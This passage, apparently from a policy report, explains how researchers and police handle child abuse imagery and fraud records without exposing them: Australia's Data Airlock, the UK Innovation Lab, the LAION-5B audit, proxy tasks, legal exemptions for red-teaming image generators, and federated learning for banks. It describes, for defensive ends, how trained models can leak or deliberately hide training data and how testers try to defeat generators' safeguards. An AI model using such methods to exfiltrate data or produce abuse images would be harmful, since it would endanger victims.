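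Rolan and colleagues make a good case that none of these measures would have been enough for their project. They are less persuasive about the airlock's security, because they designed it and report no independent attempt to break it.

### Whether a trained model may leave

A vetter can check a graph by looking at it, but a trained model is a file of millions of numbers, and looking at them will not reveal whether they preserve parts of the training images. Attackers have sometimes reconstructed training data from a model's numbers. They have also done it without access to those numbers, by sending a model many carefully chosen queries and recording how confident it was in each answer.

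A dishonest researcher could also make a model leak on purpose. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) showed that malicious training code can produce a model that passes the usual accuracy tests but reveals a significant amount of its training data. This worked even when the attacker could only send queries to the finished model. An attacker who has the model file can use a simple method, which is to hide data in the last digits of the model's numbers, where changes barely affect its answers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is about 150,000 bytes. If a model had 20 million numbers and each hid one byte, the file could hold about 130 such images.

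The paper recommends that data holders read and understand the training code before they let anyone use the model. The airlock's vetters do read the code, which is a much better safeguard than inspecting the finished model file. But they could miss well-disguised malicious code, and code written in good faith can also produce a model that memorizes too much of its training data.

The police could train the model with differential privacy, which usually makes it less accurate. The privacy guarantee would have to cover all the images of a child together, because one child may appear in hundreds of them and a model could learn that child's face without memorising any single picture. Donnellan (2019) wrote on CSIRO's website that Data61 planned to add differential privacy and cryptography to the airlock within a year.

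The version that Rolan and colleagues described in March 2022 still had no special protection for models. The classifiers were for the AFP's own use, and the police trusted the researchers not to pass them on. That was sensible for one small team, but it would not be safe for a service open to researchers around the world. An offender could use even a model that contained no trace of an image to find out which pictures escape detection.

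The safest rule is to keep the model inside the Airlock and release only its scores. A company could still test an existing detector on real images, as Rolan and colleagues proposed for a future version. However, the rule would prevent researchers from giving platforms a better classifier, because the platforms would need the model itself.

### What researchers lose by not looking

Developers normally improve a classifier by looking at its mistakes, but Dalins describes a project in which most of the team could not. With Yuriy Tyshetskiy of Data61 and others, Dalins trained an abuse image classifier, later called Stonefish, on material from 13 AFP cases. They worked on a restricted police server rather than in the airlock, under similar rules. The team replaced the filenames, which were often distressing in themselves, and kept the images encrypted except while the program was reading them.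 Over about a year, authorised police staff looked at fewer than 50 abusive or otherwise offensive images for the experiments. When a result was surprising, Dalins reviewed the file alone and told the others only whether its label was correct.

The same classifier's mistakes on lawful pictures were far more informative than the label "incorrect", because developers can look at the pictures. The ten images in a public collection that it rated most likely to show abuse included a frog on a rock, an arm with red sores and some birds in a person's hands. A developer who sees these pictures can guess that the classifier relies too much on the colour and texture of skin, and can add similar harmless pictures to the training data.

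The team also covered parts of lawful photographs and recorded how the score changed. The classifier mostly used the child's face, as it should, but it also seemed to treat an adult's prominent cheekbone as a sign of youth and to ignore people in the background. Tests like this can reveal some faults without exposing anyone to abuse images, but they cannot show which faults matter most in police data.

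Labels are harder to fix. Investigators label a whole video by the most serious thing it shows, even if that lasts only a few seconds. In one film of about 17 minutes, the classifier's output matched this label for less than a tenth of the running time. Most of the other frames may not have belonged in that category, so the apparent errors could have come from the label. Checking would have required someone to watch the film and label it frame by frame. The project's rules did not allow such viewing in bulk, and the team left videos out of the training data.

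The categories were also a problem because they were written to help courts judge how serious an offence was. One category includes lawful pictures from the same series as an illegal one, and no classifier can recognise these from the picture alone. Dalins and colleagues responded with a new labelling scheme, Majura, that records visible features and leaves the legal judgement to each country. They tested it on lawful adult material.

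Companies that handle private messages have similar difficulties. *What can Data-Centric AI Learn from Data and ML Engineering?* (2021) describes two common solutions. Engineers either see only summaries of the data, or they may look at a few records for a specific reason and the system logs each access. Police could offer researchers summaries, such as error rates by image quality or lighting, but only a police officer would be able to look at the material itself. The first airlock had no formal way for researchers to ask the police about suspicious labels and changes in the data, and Rolan and colleagues wanted one.

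### What the classifier achieved

The best published results come from Dalins' project. Its classifier worked in three steps. An existing filter first checked whether an image was pornographic, a second model detected whether it showed a child, and a third assigned it to one of the police categories. The team tested the classifier on a separate police case, on lawful adult pornography and on ImageNet, a public collection of ordinary pictures.

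| Test images | Number | Flagged as abuse | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse images (categories 1–5) | 21,175 | 9,824 | 46% |
| Adult pornography | 323,383 | 13,302 | 4.1% |
| Ordinary pictures | 649,357 | 568 | 0.09% |

The classifier missed more than half of the abuse images. Most of these misses happened in the first step, where the existing filter rejected 47% of the images because it had probably never been trained on such material. Of the images that passed, the child detector recognised 87%. The final step was weak, and only 24% of all the abuse images ended up in the correct category.

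These results are still useful for sorting files on a seized computer, where officers want to find some evidence quickly and most files are innocent. They would not justify telling an officer that a device contains no abuse imagery. The test also covered only one case, so the figures could be quite different for another offender's collection.

Wilson, Dalins and Rolan (2025), in an Australian police journal, give the classifier's accuracy as around 60–70%. This is close to its 68% detection rate for categories 2 to 4 in Dalins' test, but it detected only 38% of category 1, which made up 71% of the abuse images. Rolan and colleagues say that the airlock enabled outside researchers to develop and improve classifiers without seeing the images, but they publish no accuracy figures for those classifiers, so it is impossible to tell how much the airlock improved on the earlier work.

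### Whether the airlock still runs

Interest in the airlock was strong at first. Donnellan reported in 2019 that the Department of Home Affairs, the New South Wales police and Australia's national health statistics agency were interested, and that Data61 was adapting the system for them. In 2022 Rolan and colleagues said they were working on a second version that would connect several organisations, with each approving the jobs run on its own data.

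There is little evidence that this version opened. The joint laboratory became a larger research centre in September 2023, with four years of police funding from confiscated criminal assets, but Monash University's *Monash and AFP launch AI research centre for safer communities* does not mention the airlock among the centre's work. Wilson and colleagues write that the airlock is "under continued development" and that they intend to open it to researchers anywhere, so the worldwide access announced in 2019 was still a plan when they wrote. Their article appeared in 2025, but the description may be several years old because the article's figures on abuse reports are from 2017 and 2018.

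The laboratory has also looked for data that do not need an airlock. According to the Australian Federal Police's *AFP launches call to action to help combat child sexual abuse*, the laboratory has asked Australian adults to donate ordinary photographs of themselves as children so that it can train its tools on lawful pictures.

### The UK's Innovation Lab

The UK has a similar facility but uses it mainly to develop and test products for the police. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, invites proposals from recognised suppliers when the police have a problem that new technology might solve. If a realistic test needs abuse images, it takes place in the Innovation Lab, a secure facility at the Metropolitan Police in London. Under the rules set out in *Online child sexual abuse and exploitation (OCSAE) innovation lab* (Harrison, 2023), UK police forces and the National Crime Agency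 are jointly responsible for the data, and people can use the system only from terminals in the same building.

Metropolitan Police staff operate the system, and the lab's team runs the tests. The supplier's employees may help install and test a product under police supervision, but they have no access to the abuse data. The rules include no way for an academic to propose an independent study. A university could presumably take part as a supplier, but its product would have to be a tool for law enforcement.

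The lab holds a selection of images and videos from the national Child Abuse Image Database, along with their severity grades, hashes and links to other images in the same series. It does not hold case references or victims' details. It also buys lawful images, including adult pornography, from other organisations to use as "distraction data" when training AI. These images serve the same purpose as the adult pornography in Dalins' test, since a classifier trained only on abuse images cannot learn to tell them apart from other images.

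The police may use the abuse images because data protection law allows them to process sensitive data for law enforcement. The grounds include their legal duties, substantial public interest, protecting people's vital interests and safeguarding children. The police do not ask for consent, because many of the people in the images are unidentified and contacting them could endanger an investigation or a rescue. When the police delete an image from the national database, it stays in the lab until the next periodic update, and there is no way to remove a single image sooner.

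The lab has helped create tools that police can use. The Home Office's *Pioneering new tools to be rolled out in fight against child abusers* announced three in 2019, when the database contained 13 million images. One searches seized devices for known images, another matches scenes to help identify victims, and the third sorts images by severity. The Home Office expected the sorting tool to raise the number of images graded per hour from 200 to as many as 2,000, though officers would still have to look at them. But the Metropolitan Police, which hosts the lab, was still only exploring AI for grading such images in April 2026, as Police Professional's *MPS explores use of AI to quickly identify CSA victims* (2026) reported.

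The British have also been more willing to let a model leave the lab. A police officer checks everything a product generates for images and personal data before it leaves. Yet the technology company Roke sells a classifier that it says is built on the national database, and its *Vigil AI* offers the classifier to online platforms as well as public agencies. Vigil AI was one of the lab's partners in 2019, so a model trained on police images appears to have become a commercial product. The lab's published rules do not explain how an officer would check a model for hidden traces of its training data.

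A platform that buys such a classifier can scan its uploads without ever holding the police images. This is a large benefit, and Australia's rule of police use only would prevent it. But outsiders cannot judge how well the classifier works. Rashid, May-Chahal and Peersman write in *Weakening end-to-end encryption considered harmful* that nobody has ever independently and publicly evaluated the industry's tools for protecting children online. There is also no test collection diverse enough to show whether the tools recognise victims of every age, gender and ethnicity. The Innovation Lab has the images for such a test, but its reports go to suppliers, the police and the Home Office.

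## Checking AI models and training data for abuse imagery

The Australian and British police facilities run outside code on images that officers have seized. They don't help researchers check whether the pictures companies use to train AI include abuse images, or whether a finished model can produce new ones. Anyone can obtain some of these datasets and models without permission, but researchers who find or generate abuse images may then possess them illegally.

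### The LAION-5B audit

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. The German non-profit LAION published it for training AI. The list doesn't contain the images, so developers have to download them. According to 404 Media, Stability AI funded the dataset's development, and the popular image generator Stable Diffusion uses it.

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without looking at any abuse images. LAION had published scores from a classifier that estimated how likely each image was to be unsafe, which usually meant sexual. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) checked links with very high scores using PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's perceptual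 hash with lists of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity able to view such material, then verified the matches.

Thiel also looked for abuse images that were missing from the hash lists. Software can describe a picture as a long list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar numbers. Thiel searched for the pictures whose numbers were closest to those of confirmed images, and found new candidates for the Canadian centre to check.

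The audit found more than 3,200 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed over 1,000 of them, according to DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023). The dataset contained about 5.8 billion images (Fortune, 2023), so roughly 1 in 1.8 million was a suspected abuse image. A random sample of a million images would more likely than not have contained none, so Thiel had to start with the images most likely to be illegal.

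This choice also means that the count is a minimum. The search missed any abuse image that LAION's classifier had given a low score, unless it happened to resemble a confirmed one. Hash lists are incomplete, and many links had stopped working by 2023, so Thiel could not check those images, although developers who had downloaded them earlier might still have copies. Some of the 2,200 or so unconfirmed images may therefore also have shown abuse. To estimate the true total, Thiel would also have needed a random sample of many millions of low-scoring images.

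LAION took its datasets offline "in an abundance of caution", Fortune reported. 404 Media found public chats from before the audit in which LAION's leaders discussed the risk of collecting abuse images. Taking down the list did not remove existing copies. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to prevent it.

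In August 2024 LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. These included links to the images that the audit had confirmed. But the cleaned version could still link to abuse images that nobody has catalogued, and models trained on the old version remain in use.

The Stanford researchers thought the images probably affected what the models could produce, even though the images were a tiny part of the training data. They also pointed out that some victims appeared many times. The audit could not measure the images' effect on the models because it examined only the training data.

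Thiel could do the audit only because LAION had published its list. Most leading AI companies keep their training data secret, so an outsider cannot check whether they filtered it any better. A company could run the same hash check itself and publish the result, but readers would have to trust its account of which data it had checked.

### Training on a substitute task

Hash lists cannot recognise new abuse images, and researchers can rarely train a classifier on real ones. They usually train it instead on a proxy task, which uses lawful data and should teach the model something useful for detecting abuse images. Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "proxy task" and a procedure for choosing such tasks in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*. They work at universities in Brazil and the UK, and one also belongs to the Brazilian Federal Police.

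They avoid training on real images mainly because attackers can sometimes recover training data from a finished model. Citing a 2021 document, they write that the UK forbids even the police to train models on the national Child Abuse Image Database. That rule is hard to reconcile with the company Roke's claim that it built a classifier on the same database.

Researchers had used proxy tasks for more than a decade without calling them that. The most common were detecting nudity and estimating age. A nudity detector easily confuses abuse images with lawful pornography. Police officers interviewed in earlier studies said that nudity alone does not make an image indecent, and that a child's pose or other pictures found with the image can be better evidence. Age estimation requires photographs of children, which researchers have often taken from existing collections. A UNICEF report advises against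 collecting such pictures online without proper consent.

Coelho and colleagues argue that a proxy task should also copy the conditions of police work, such as slow computers, badly lit pictures and very few labelled examples. A classifier that needs 100,000 labelled images is of little use to a police force that wants to spare its officers from labelling them.

| Step | What happens | Who handles abuse images |
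|---|---|---|
| 1. Study the problem | Police and earlier research identify useful features and practical limits | Police only |
| 2. Define the task | Researchers choose public datasets and a way to score models | Nobody |
| 3. Test existing models | Researchers find out how well current methods do on the public data | Nobody |
| 4. Improve them | Researchers develop a better model for the task | Nobody |
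| 5. Test on real images | Police help to evaluate the finished model, and the results inform the next round | Police only |

### Recognising rooms

Coelho and colleagues tried the procedure on recognising the kind of room in a photograph, a task unrelated to nudity or age. Abuse images rarely show public places, and police officers had said that the surroundings and objects in a picture could be clues. The public test data covered eight kinds of indoor scene, including bedrooms, classrooms and swimming pools.

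To work with very few labelled examples, they used few-shot learning. During training, a model learns to turn each photograph *x* into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*), so that pictures of the same kind of room get similar lists. The user then gives it five labelled examples of each kind. The model averages the five lists for room *k* to get a typical list, *c*ₖ, and assigns a new picture to the room whose typical list is most similar:

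predicted room = the *k* for which similarity(*f*(*x*), *c*ₖ) is highest.

Training ends before the model processes any police images, so the five examples the police provide do not change the numbers inside it. The model file therefore cannot preserve any part of the examples, and police forces can share it. The forces should still keep the examples and the lists computed from them private. Coelho and colleagues note that attackers have recovered details of pictures from the codes produced by NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash.

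The researchers compared eleven existing methods on public photographs, and the best reached 52.9% accuracy. The same method reached 71.9% when they first trained it on a much larger collection of ordinary pictures. With that initial training but no training on rooms, it scored 69.8%, so the proxy task of training on rooms added only about two percentage points. After some adjustments, the final model scored 73.5% on new public photographs.

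For the last step, a federal police agent labelled the rooms in 374 images chosen at random from a police collection of 4,592. The collection included confirmed and suspected abuse images, lawful pornography, drawings and ordinary pictures of people. The sample contained only six of the eight kinds of scene.

| Images the model had to classify | Source of the five examples per room | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
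| Public photographs | The same public test set | 73.5% |
| Public photographs | A separate public set | 69.3% |
| Police images | Police images | 63.4% |
| Police images | Public photographs | 43.4% |

Even the lowest score is well above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight rooms, and an earlier model trained on the same public scenes had scored 36.7%. Coelho and colleagues give a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points for both police results, but this covers only the variation from choosing different examples 10,000 times. The sample of 374 images adds an uncertainty of about five points either way to the 63.4%. The drop from 73.5% is still too large for chance to explain.

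### What the distance costs

The model's accuracy on police images was 20 points higher when its examples came from police images rather than public photographs, although part of this gain may have come from having only six rooms to choose from. With public examples, it mistook most living rooms for bedrooms or children's rooms. Police officers had noted that the bedrooms in the public collection often looked as if they came from a magazine. A model that learns from such pictures may do worst on the homes of poorer families, and researchers working only with public data would not notice.

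Recognising a room is also very different from recognising abuse, which the researchers tested on the whole police collection by giving the model five examples of each of the collection's six categories. The model chose the right category 50.8% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing, but it often confused ordinary pictures of people with abuse. When the researchers counted everything except abuse and suspected abuse as "not abuse", the score was 53.4%. The paper does not make clear whether this left two categories or three. Guessing would score 33% with three categories and 50% with two, so if there were two, the model did hardly better than guessing.

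The model classified 65.4% of images correctly on a separate police test collection of over 2,000 images. Abuse images made up half of each test, so guessing would again have scored 50%. The model was good at recognising abuse images but wrongly flagged many others, probably because they contained nudity. On a seized computer, where most files are innocent, these false alarms would greatly outnumber the correct detections.

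Dalins' classifier, which the Australian team trained on police images, caught 46% of abuse images and correctly passed 96% of adult pornography, which would give it a score of about 71% by a similar measure. The two tests used different images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can come fairly close without training on any abuse images. Neither model would be accurate enough to use alone. Coelho and colleagues propose combining the room model with others that detect age, nudity or particular objects.

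Other scientists can repeat most of the work in this procedure, which is an advantage over the Data Airlock. The researchers published their code and the new dataset of scenes, so anyone can check the first 73.5%. Only the police can check the rest, and they decide who gets a final test. A researcher without a police partner can complete the middle three steps but will not find out whether the model works on real images.

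### Why testing a model can be a crime

A model may still be able to produce abuse images after they are removed from its training data, because its output is not limited to copies of the images it was trained on. The direct way to check is to prompt the model for such an image, but if its safeguards fail, the test creates one. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the law, confirms that it is already illegal in the UK to create or possess an AI-generated abuse image. A company whose test produces one can therefore commit an offence.

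A test that produces nothing illegal is hard to interpret, because the safeguards may be strong or the tester may not have tried hard enough. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* concludes that under the old law developers could not tell when safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* advises companies to imitate real offenders when red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), while "remaining within applicable legal boundaries". A company may not be able to do both when it tests a model that generates images.

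Companies can test related but lawful requests instead, such as requests for adult sexual images. This is also a proxy task and has the same weakness, because a model that refuses every lawful request in the test might still comply with an unlawful one. Eyes-off analysis would not solve the legal problem either. A computer could score and delete each image before anyone saw it, which would protect staff from trauma, but the computer would still have made the image.

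### The UK's authorised testers

On 12 November 2025 the British government announced a way around this problem. Its bill already contained a power to authorise tests of tools built to generate child abuse images. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the new version also covers advice on grooming children, extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. He presented it to the House of Lords later that month (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

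Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against specified criminal charges. Testers may check whether someone built or adapted a technology, such as a seized program, to create prohibited material, or whether a technology such as a company's general image generator could be used to create it.

The Act does not limit who can become a tester. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and child protection charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and has them removed. Government staff could also qualify. The announcement does not mention universities, but the minister could authorise one.

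The Act sets no conditions for the tests. The regulations may set them or let the minister do so, and the minister may also be able to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Testers may have to pay fees to cover the government's costs, and breaking a condition could become a crime punishable by a fine. The government promised to set up a group of experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards that protect sensitive data, stop illegal images from leaking and support the people who do the tests.

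Parliament must approve the regulations but not the individual authorisations. According to the UK government's memorandum, this lets ministers keep up with changes in technology and avoid gaps in testing. It also gives ministers wide discretion, since the same minister would choose the testers, set their conditions and decide whether they had complied.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026. Section 111 took effect on 29 June, but this brought into force only the power to make regulations. A company that tests its model as the Act envisages has no defence under section 111 until the government has made the regulations and authorised it.

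The Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool designed or adapted to generate child abuse images. The offence carries up to five years in prison, but it was not yet in force in August 2026. It is aimed at offenders who adapt models for this purpose, not at the developers of general models. Once it takes effect, an organisation such as the IWF may need the testing defence even to keep one of these tools for study. The police and others have a separate defence if they can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

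### Testing under US law

US law is less clear, because the Constitution protects some images that would be illegal in the UK. *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) explains that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech covers some AI-generated abuse images but not others. Faked pornographic images of real teenage girls, for example, are not protected.

This distinction does little to help testers, because they can't know in advance what a model will produce. An image meant to show an imaginary child could resemble a real one, and the LAION-5B audit showed that image generators may have learned from pictures of real victims. Platforms don't rely on the distinction either. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, expects them to report all such images, which would add to the more than 30 million reports a year that the US reporting system already had to handle.

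Pfefferkorn argues that US law does not adequately protect well-meaning testers or distinguish them from malicious users, and that this deters companies from testing, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a Stanford proposal for Congress to create a safe harbour that would protect companies from prosecution when they test their models for abuse imagery. According to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*, she called for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbour in January 2026, after X's chatbot Grok had generated sexualised images of people without their consent.

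### Whether testers should be exempt

Supporters of an exemption argue that prevention is better than removing images after someone has made and shared them. Tens of millions of people use the main companies' models every day, so even a rare failure could produce many images. The British government also pointed to IWF figures, in which reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025.

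That increase is less clear evidence than it seems, because each report refers to a web page, which may contain one image or many. The number of AI-generated images and videos that the IWF found fell by 14% over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560. But the most serious category grew, and so did the number of videos. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated videos in the whole of 2025, and the government's percentage implies that it found only 13 the year before.

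The main moral objection to testing is that it creates abuse images. If the people in them are imaginary, the harm is mostly to the staff who have to look at them and to anyone affected by a leak. The harm is more serious if the model reproduces a real child. The IWF found a web page with links to adapted models that imitated 128 named victims. Testing one of those models could create new abuse images of a real victim. A researcher can learn a good deal from such a model's description and origin without running it. The case for testing is much stronger for a general product before its release, because the company can still fix it.

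An exemption could also give offenders an excuse. Britain reduces this risk by requiring the minister to authorise each tester in advance. A safe harbour open to anyone acting in good faith would allow more independent research, but the police and courts would have to judge a suspect's intentions afterwards. Ministers wanted the power to create a new offence because even an authorised tester might fail "substantially to comply" with safety conditions, a danger the UK government mentions in its memorandum.

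Testing can help a company improve the safeguards on its own service, but the company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded and adapted. Many of the worst images may come from these models, so an exemption for testing would not replace the new offence of supplying such models.

British campaigners have criticised the scheme mainly for being voluntary. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reported that the children's charity NSPCC welcomed it but wanted testing to be compulsory. The Act removes a legal obstacle to testing but does not require companies to test. It also does not require them to let outside testers examine models kept on their own servers, or to publish test results. A company could discover that its model produces abuse images and release it anyway without telling the public about the test. The minister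 could prevent this by authorising only companies that agree to report their results to a regulator. Companies would not have to publish the prompts that defeated their safeguards.

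## Fraud records: synthetic data and federated learning

Researchers may lawfully look at fraud records, unlike abuse images, but no single organisation has all the evidence. As in the motorbike scam, it is divided between platforms, messaging services, banks and the police, and the money often moves on through more accounts. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) explains that laundering networks spread payments across dozens of banks so that no single bank can see the pattern.

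Most victims never appear in police files. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams* (2026), a survey of 58,900 adults in 42 markets, found that 9% had lost money to a scam in the past year and 3% had reported one to the authorities. Even if everyone who reported a scam had lost money, two thirds of those who lost money would be missing from official records.

Criminals hold some of the most complete records of fraud. Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil to a scam centre in Myanmar, and he smuggled out records of some 50,000 people he had targeted in one month, in at least 17 countries. The targets' banks would have had records only of those who paid. According to *How global scammers use U.S. tech to fleece people* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and FRONTLINE, he posed as a Singaporean woman and chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift,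 using software built on American AI models.

Data protection, bank confidentiality and competition rules limit what firms can tell each other, and a payment abroad may come under several countries' laws. However, the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 protects certain firms from claims for breach of confidence when they share customer information to fight economic crime. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act gives American financial institutions similar protection when they exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. According to DSIT, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill, which became law in 2025, also includes rules to support sharing that helps prevent crime.

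Sharing under such rules can be useful. *Starlit* (Abadi, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) cites Cifas, a British non-profit fraud database whose members reported over 350,000 cases in 2019 and prevented £1.5 billion of fraud. But these exceptions exist for firms that fight crime, and they give outside researchers no right to the records.

### The prize challenges

In July 2022 the British and American governments launched a competition for ways to train AI models on several organisations' data without the organisations revealing their data to each other. In the financial crime track, competitors had to help SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages, recognise payments unusual enough to suggest fraud or money laundering.

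SWIFT's part of the data contained each payment's amount, currency and time, along with the names, addresses and account numbers of the sender and recipient. The banks' part contained account details and flags, such as "recently opened", "under monitoring" or "frozen". Neither side was allowed to see the other's data. All of the data was synthetic, and UKRI's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners* credits SWIFT, two large banks and the synthetic data company MOSTLY AI with creating it. The development data had about four million rows and covered roughly a month of payments between 50 institutions.

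Competitors first submitted a concept paper and then working code. In the last phase, independent red teams attacked the systems to try to reconstruct the private data. A panel of experts chose the winners, taking the attacks into account. This was a stronger check than any reported for the Data Airlock.

The model had to give each payment a score between 0 and 1. DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge*, the page of the competition's technical host, explains how the organisers measured accuracy. They ranked the payments from most to least suspicious and calculated

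AUPRC = Σ (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) × *P*ₙ,

where *P*ₙ and *R*ₙ are the precision and recall if SWIFT flags the *n* most suspicious payments. Recall rises only when the list reaches another true anomaly, so the result is the average precision at those points. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores about the base rate, which was close to 0.001 in one version of the data.

### Two banks and one model

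Competitors had to use federated learning, in which several data holders train one model by exchanging model updates but not records. Suppose Bank A has 30,000 labelled payments and Bank B has 10,000. Both start with the same model, in which a number *w* controls how much the fraud score rises when a customer pays an account for the first time. At the start, *w* is 0.2. Each bank trains its copy on its own payments. Bank A's number rises to 0.4, while Bank B, which has seen more scams of this kind, ends up with 0.8. A coordinator averages the two in proportion to the number of payments:

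*w* = (30,000 × 0.4 + 10,000 × 0.8) / 40,000 = 0.5.

Both banks continue training from 0.5, and the process repeats until the model stops improving. The finished model reflects all 40,000 payments, although neither bank has seen the other's. Real models contain thousands or millions of such numbers, and the coordinator averages each one the same way.

Simple averaging works when the banks hold the same kind of information about different customers, but SWIFT and the banks held different information about the same payment. *HybridFL* (Khan, ten Thij and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having each bank's model turn an account's details into a short list of numbers. SWIFT's model combines the lists from the sender's and recipient's banks with its own information and calculates a score. SWIFT then sends each bank the corrections for its part of the model.

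An update can reveal the record behind it even if the record never leaves the bank. Suppose a bank trains a simple linear model on one payment, the £1,800 for the motorbike, sent at 11 p.m. The correction to each number in the model is proportional to the model's error multiplied by the matching detail of the payment, and the correction to the constant term is proportional to the error alone. With an error of 0.5, the three corrections are in the proportions 900 (amount), 11.5 (hour) and 0.5 (constant). Dividing the first two by the third gives 1,800 and 23, the exact amount and hour.

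Banks normally train on many payments at once, which mixes the corrections together and makes individual payments much harder to recover, but does not remove the risk. In *Efficient Vertical Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Qiu, Pan and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier systems for exchanging such corrections with little attention to privacy. Khan and colleagues' system shares the lists of numbers without extra protection, and they leave what these lists reveal as a question for future work.

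### The winning designs

Qiu's team at the University of Cambridge shared the UK's first prize with Starlit, a system built by the company Privitar and two universities. The Cambridge system hid each bank's update and revealed only the total. In a simple version, two banks agree on a secret number, say 7. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. The coordinator cannot read either update, but the sum is correct because the sevens cancel out. Qiu and colleagues found that their method did not reduce the model's performance and was at least 900 times faster than homomorphic encryption.

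Abadi and colleagues, who built a rival system called Starlit, object that a masking scheme by Qiu's team fails if even one bank does not send its message, because that bank's secret numbers then remain in the total. This could be a serious practical problem for a network of hundreds of banks.

Starlit used cryptography to let SWIFT and a bank check whether they had the same name and address for a customer, since a mismatch can be a sign of fraud. The banks also had to reveal whether an account was under suspicion. Each bank sent its flags to an independent collector, labelled with random identifiers instead of names, and randomly changed a few of them first. This last step is a form of differential privacy. In its simplest version, the bank reverses a flag with probability

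1 / (e^ε + 1).

Abadi and colleagues chose ε = 10 for their final settings, which gives much weaker formal protection than the noise in Facebook's URLs dataset, where ε was 0.349. With the simple version, a bank would reverse only about one flag in 22,000, or about 23 among the 500,000 accounts in the data, so anyone who saw a flag could be almost certain that it was true. Starlit's privacy therefore depends mainly on the collector not finding out whose flags it has. The security proof assumes that every participant follows the rules, even if some are curious about the others' data.

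Adding so little noise made sense because it limited false flags. If 1% of the 500,000 accounts were suspicious, 5,000 would be flagged. Reversing 1% of all flags at random would keep 4,950 true flags but add false ones to 4,950 innocent accounts, so half of all the flags would be wrong. Abadi and colleagues found that even a small increase in false flags made the model noticeably worse.

### Accuracy compared with pooled data

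Abadi and colleagues compare Starlit's best AUPRC, 0.652, with a baseline of 0.4715, but the baseline used decision trees with three levels and the best version of Starlit used five. With three levels, Starlit also scored 0.4715. The improvement came from the deeper trees and does not show that federated learning was better than pooling the data. Starlit performs the same calculations as ordinary training but on encrypted numbers, so any loss of accuracy should come from the noise in the flags.

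Khan and colleagues offer a clearer comparison. They later trained three models on data that SWIFT had made for the competition, though they had not entered it. About one payment in 900 was anomalous, or roughly 1,100 in a million. The last two columns apply each model's published recall and precision to a million payments.

| Data used for training | AUPRC | Anomalies found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
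| SWIFT and bank data, pooled | 0.84 | about 910 | very few |
| SWIFT and bank data, federated | 0.78 | about 830 | about 70 |
| SWIFT data only | 0.65 | about 210 | very few |

Federated learning achieved about two thirds of the AUPRC improvement that pooling the data would have brought. At the chosen threshold, it found about four times as many anomalies as SWIFT could find alone.

Other experiments also found that federated models outperformed models that banks trained alone. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.903 for a federated model, 0.925 for a pooled one and 0.643 for models that each simulated bank trained alone. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* used a well-known public set of real card payments, divided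 among ten simulated banks. The federated model caught 91.2% of the fraud, compared with an average of 68% for the separate models.

Dividing one dataset into ten parts avoids much of what makes cooperation between real banks difficult. The parts share a format and a definition of fraud. Real banks must first work out which of their records refer to the same person, and *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) notes that they can often only estimate how likely a match is. The paper also describes a shortage of the good labels that banks need to train a reliable model. In the competition, account numbers linked the two sides' records, and every payment came with a correct label.

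### How synthetic fraud is made

SWIFT made its records by drawing values from simple statistical distributions, without using real payments as a model. DrivenData states that the data have none of the statistical properties of SWIFT's real traffic. This protects privacy well, because the records contain no real customers for an attacker to identify, but it also makes the accuracy figures weak evidence of how well the models would detect real fraud. SWIFT released a second version in December 2022 that was meant to be more realistic.

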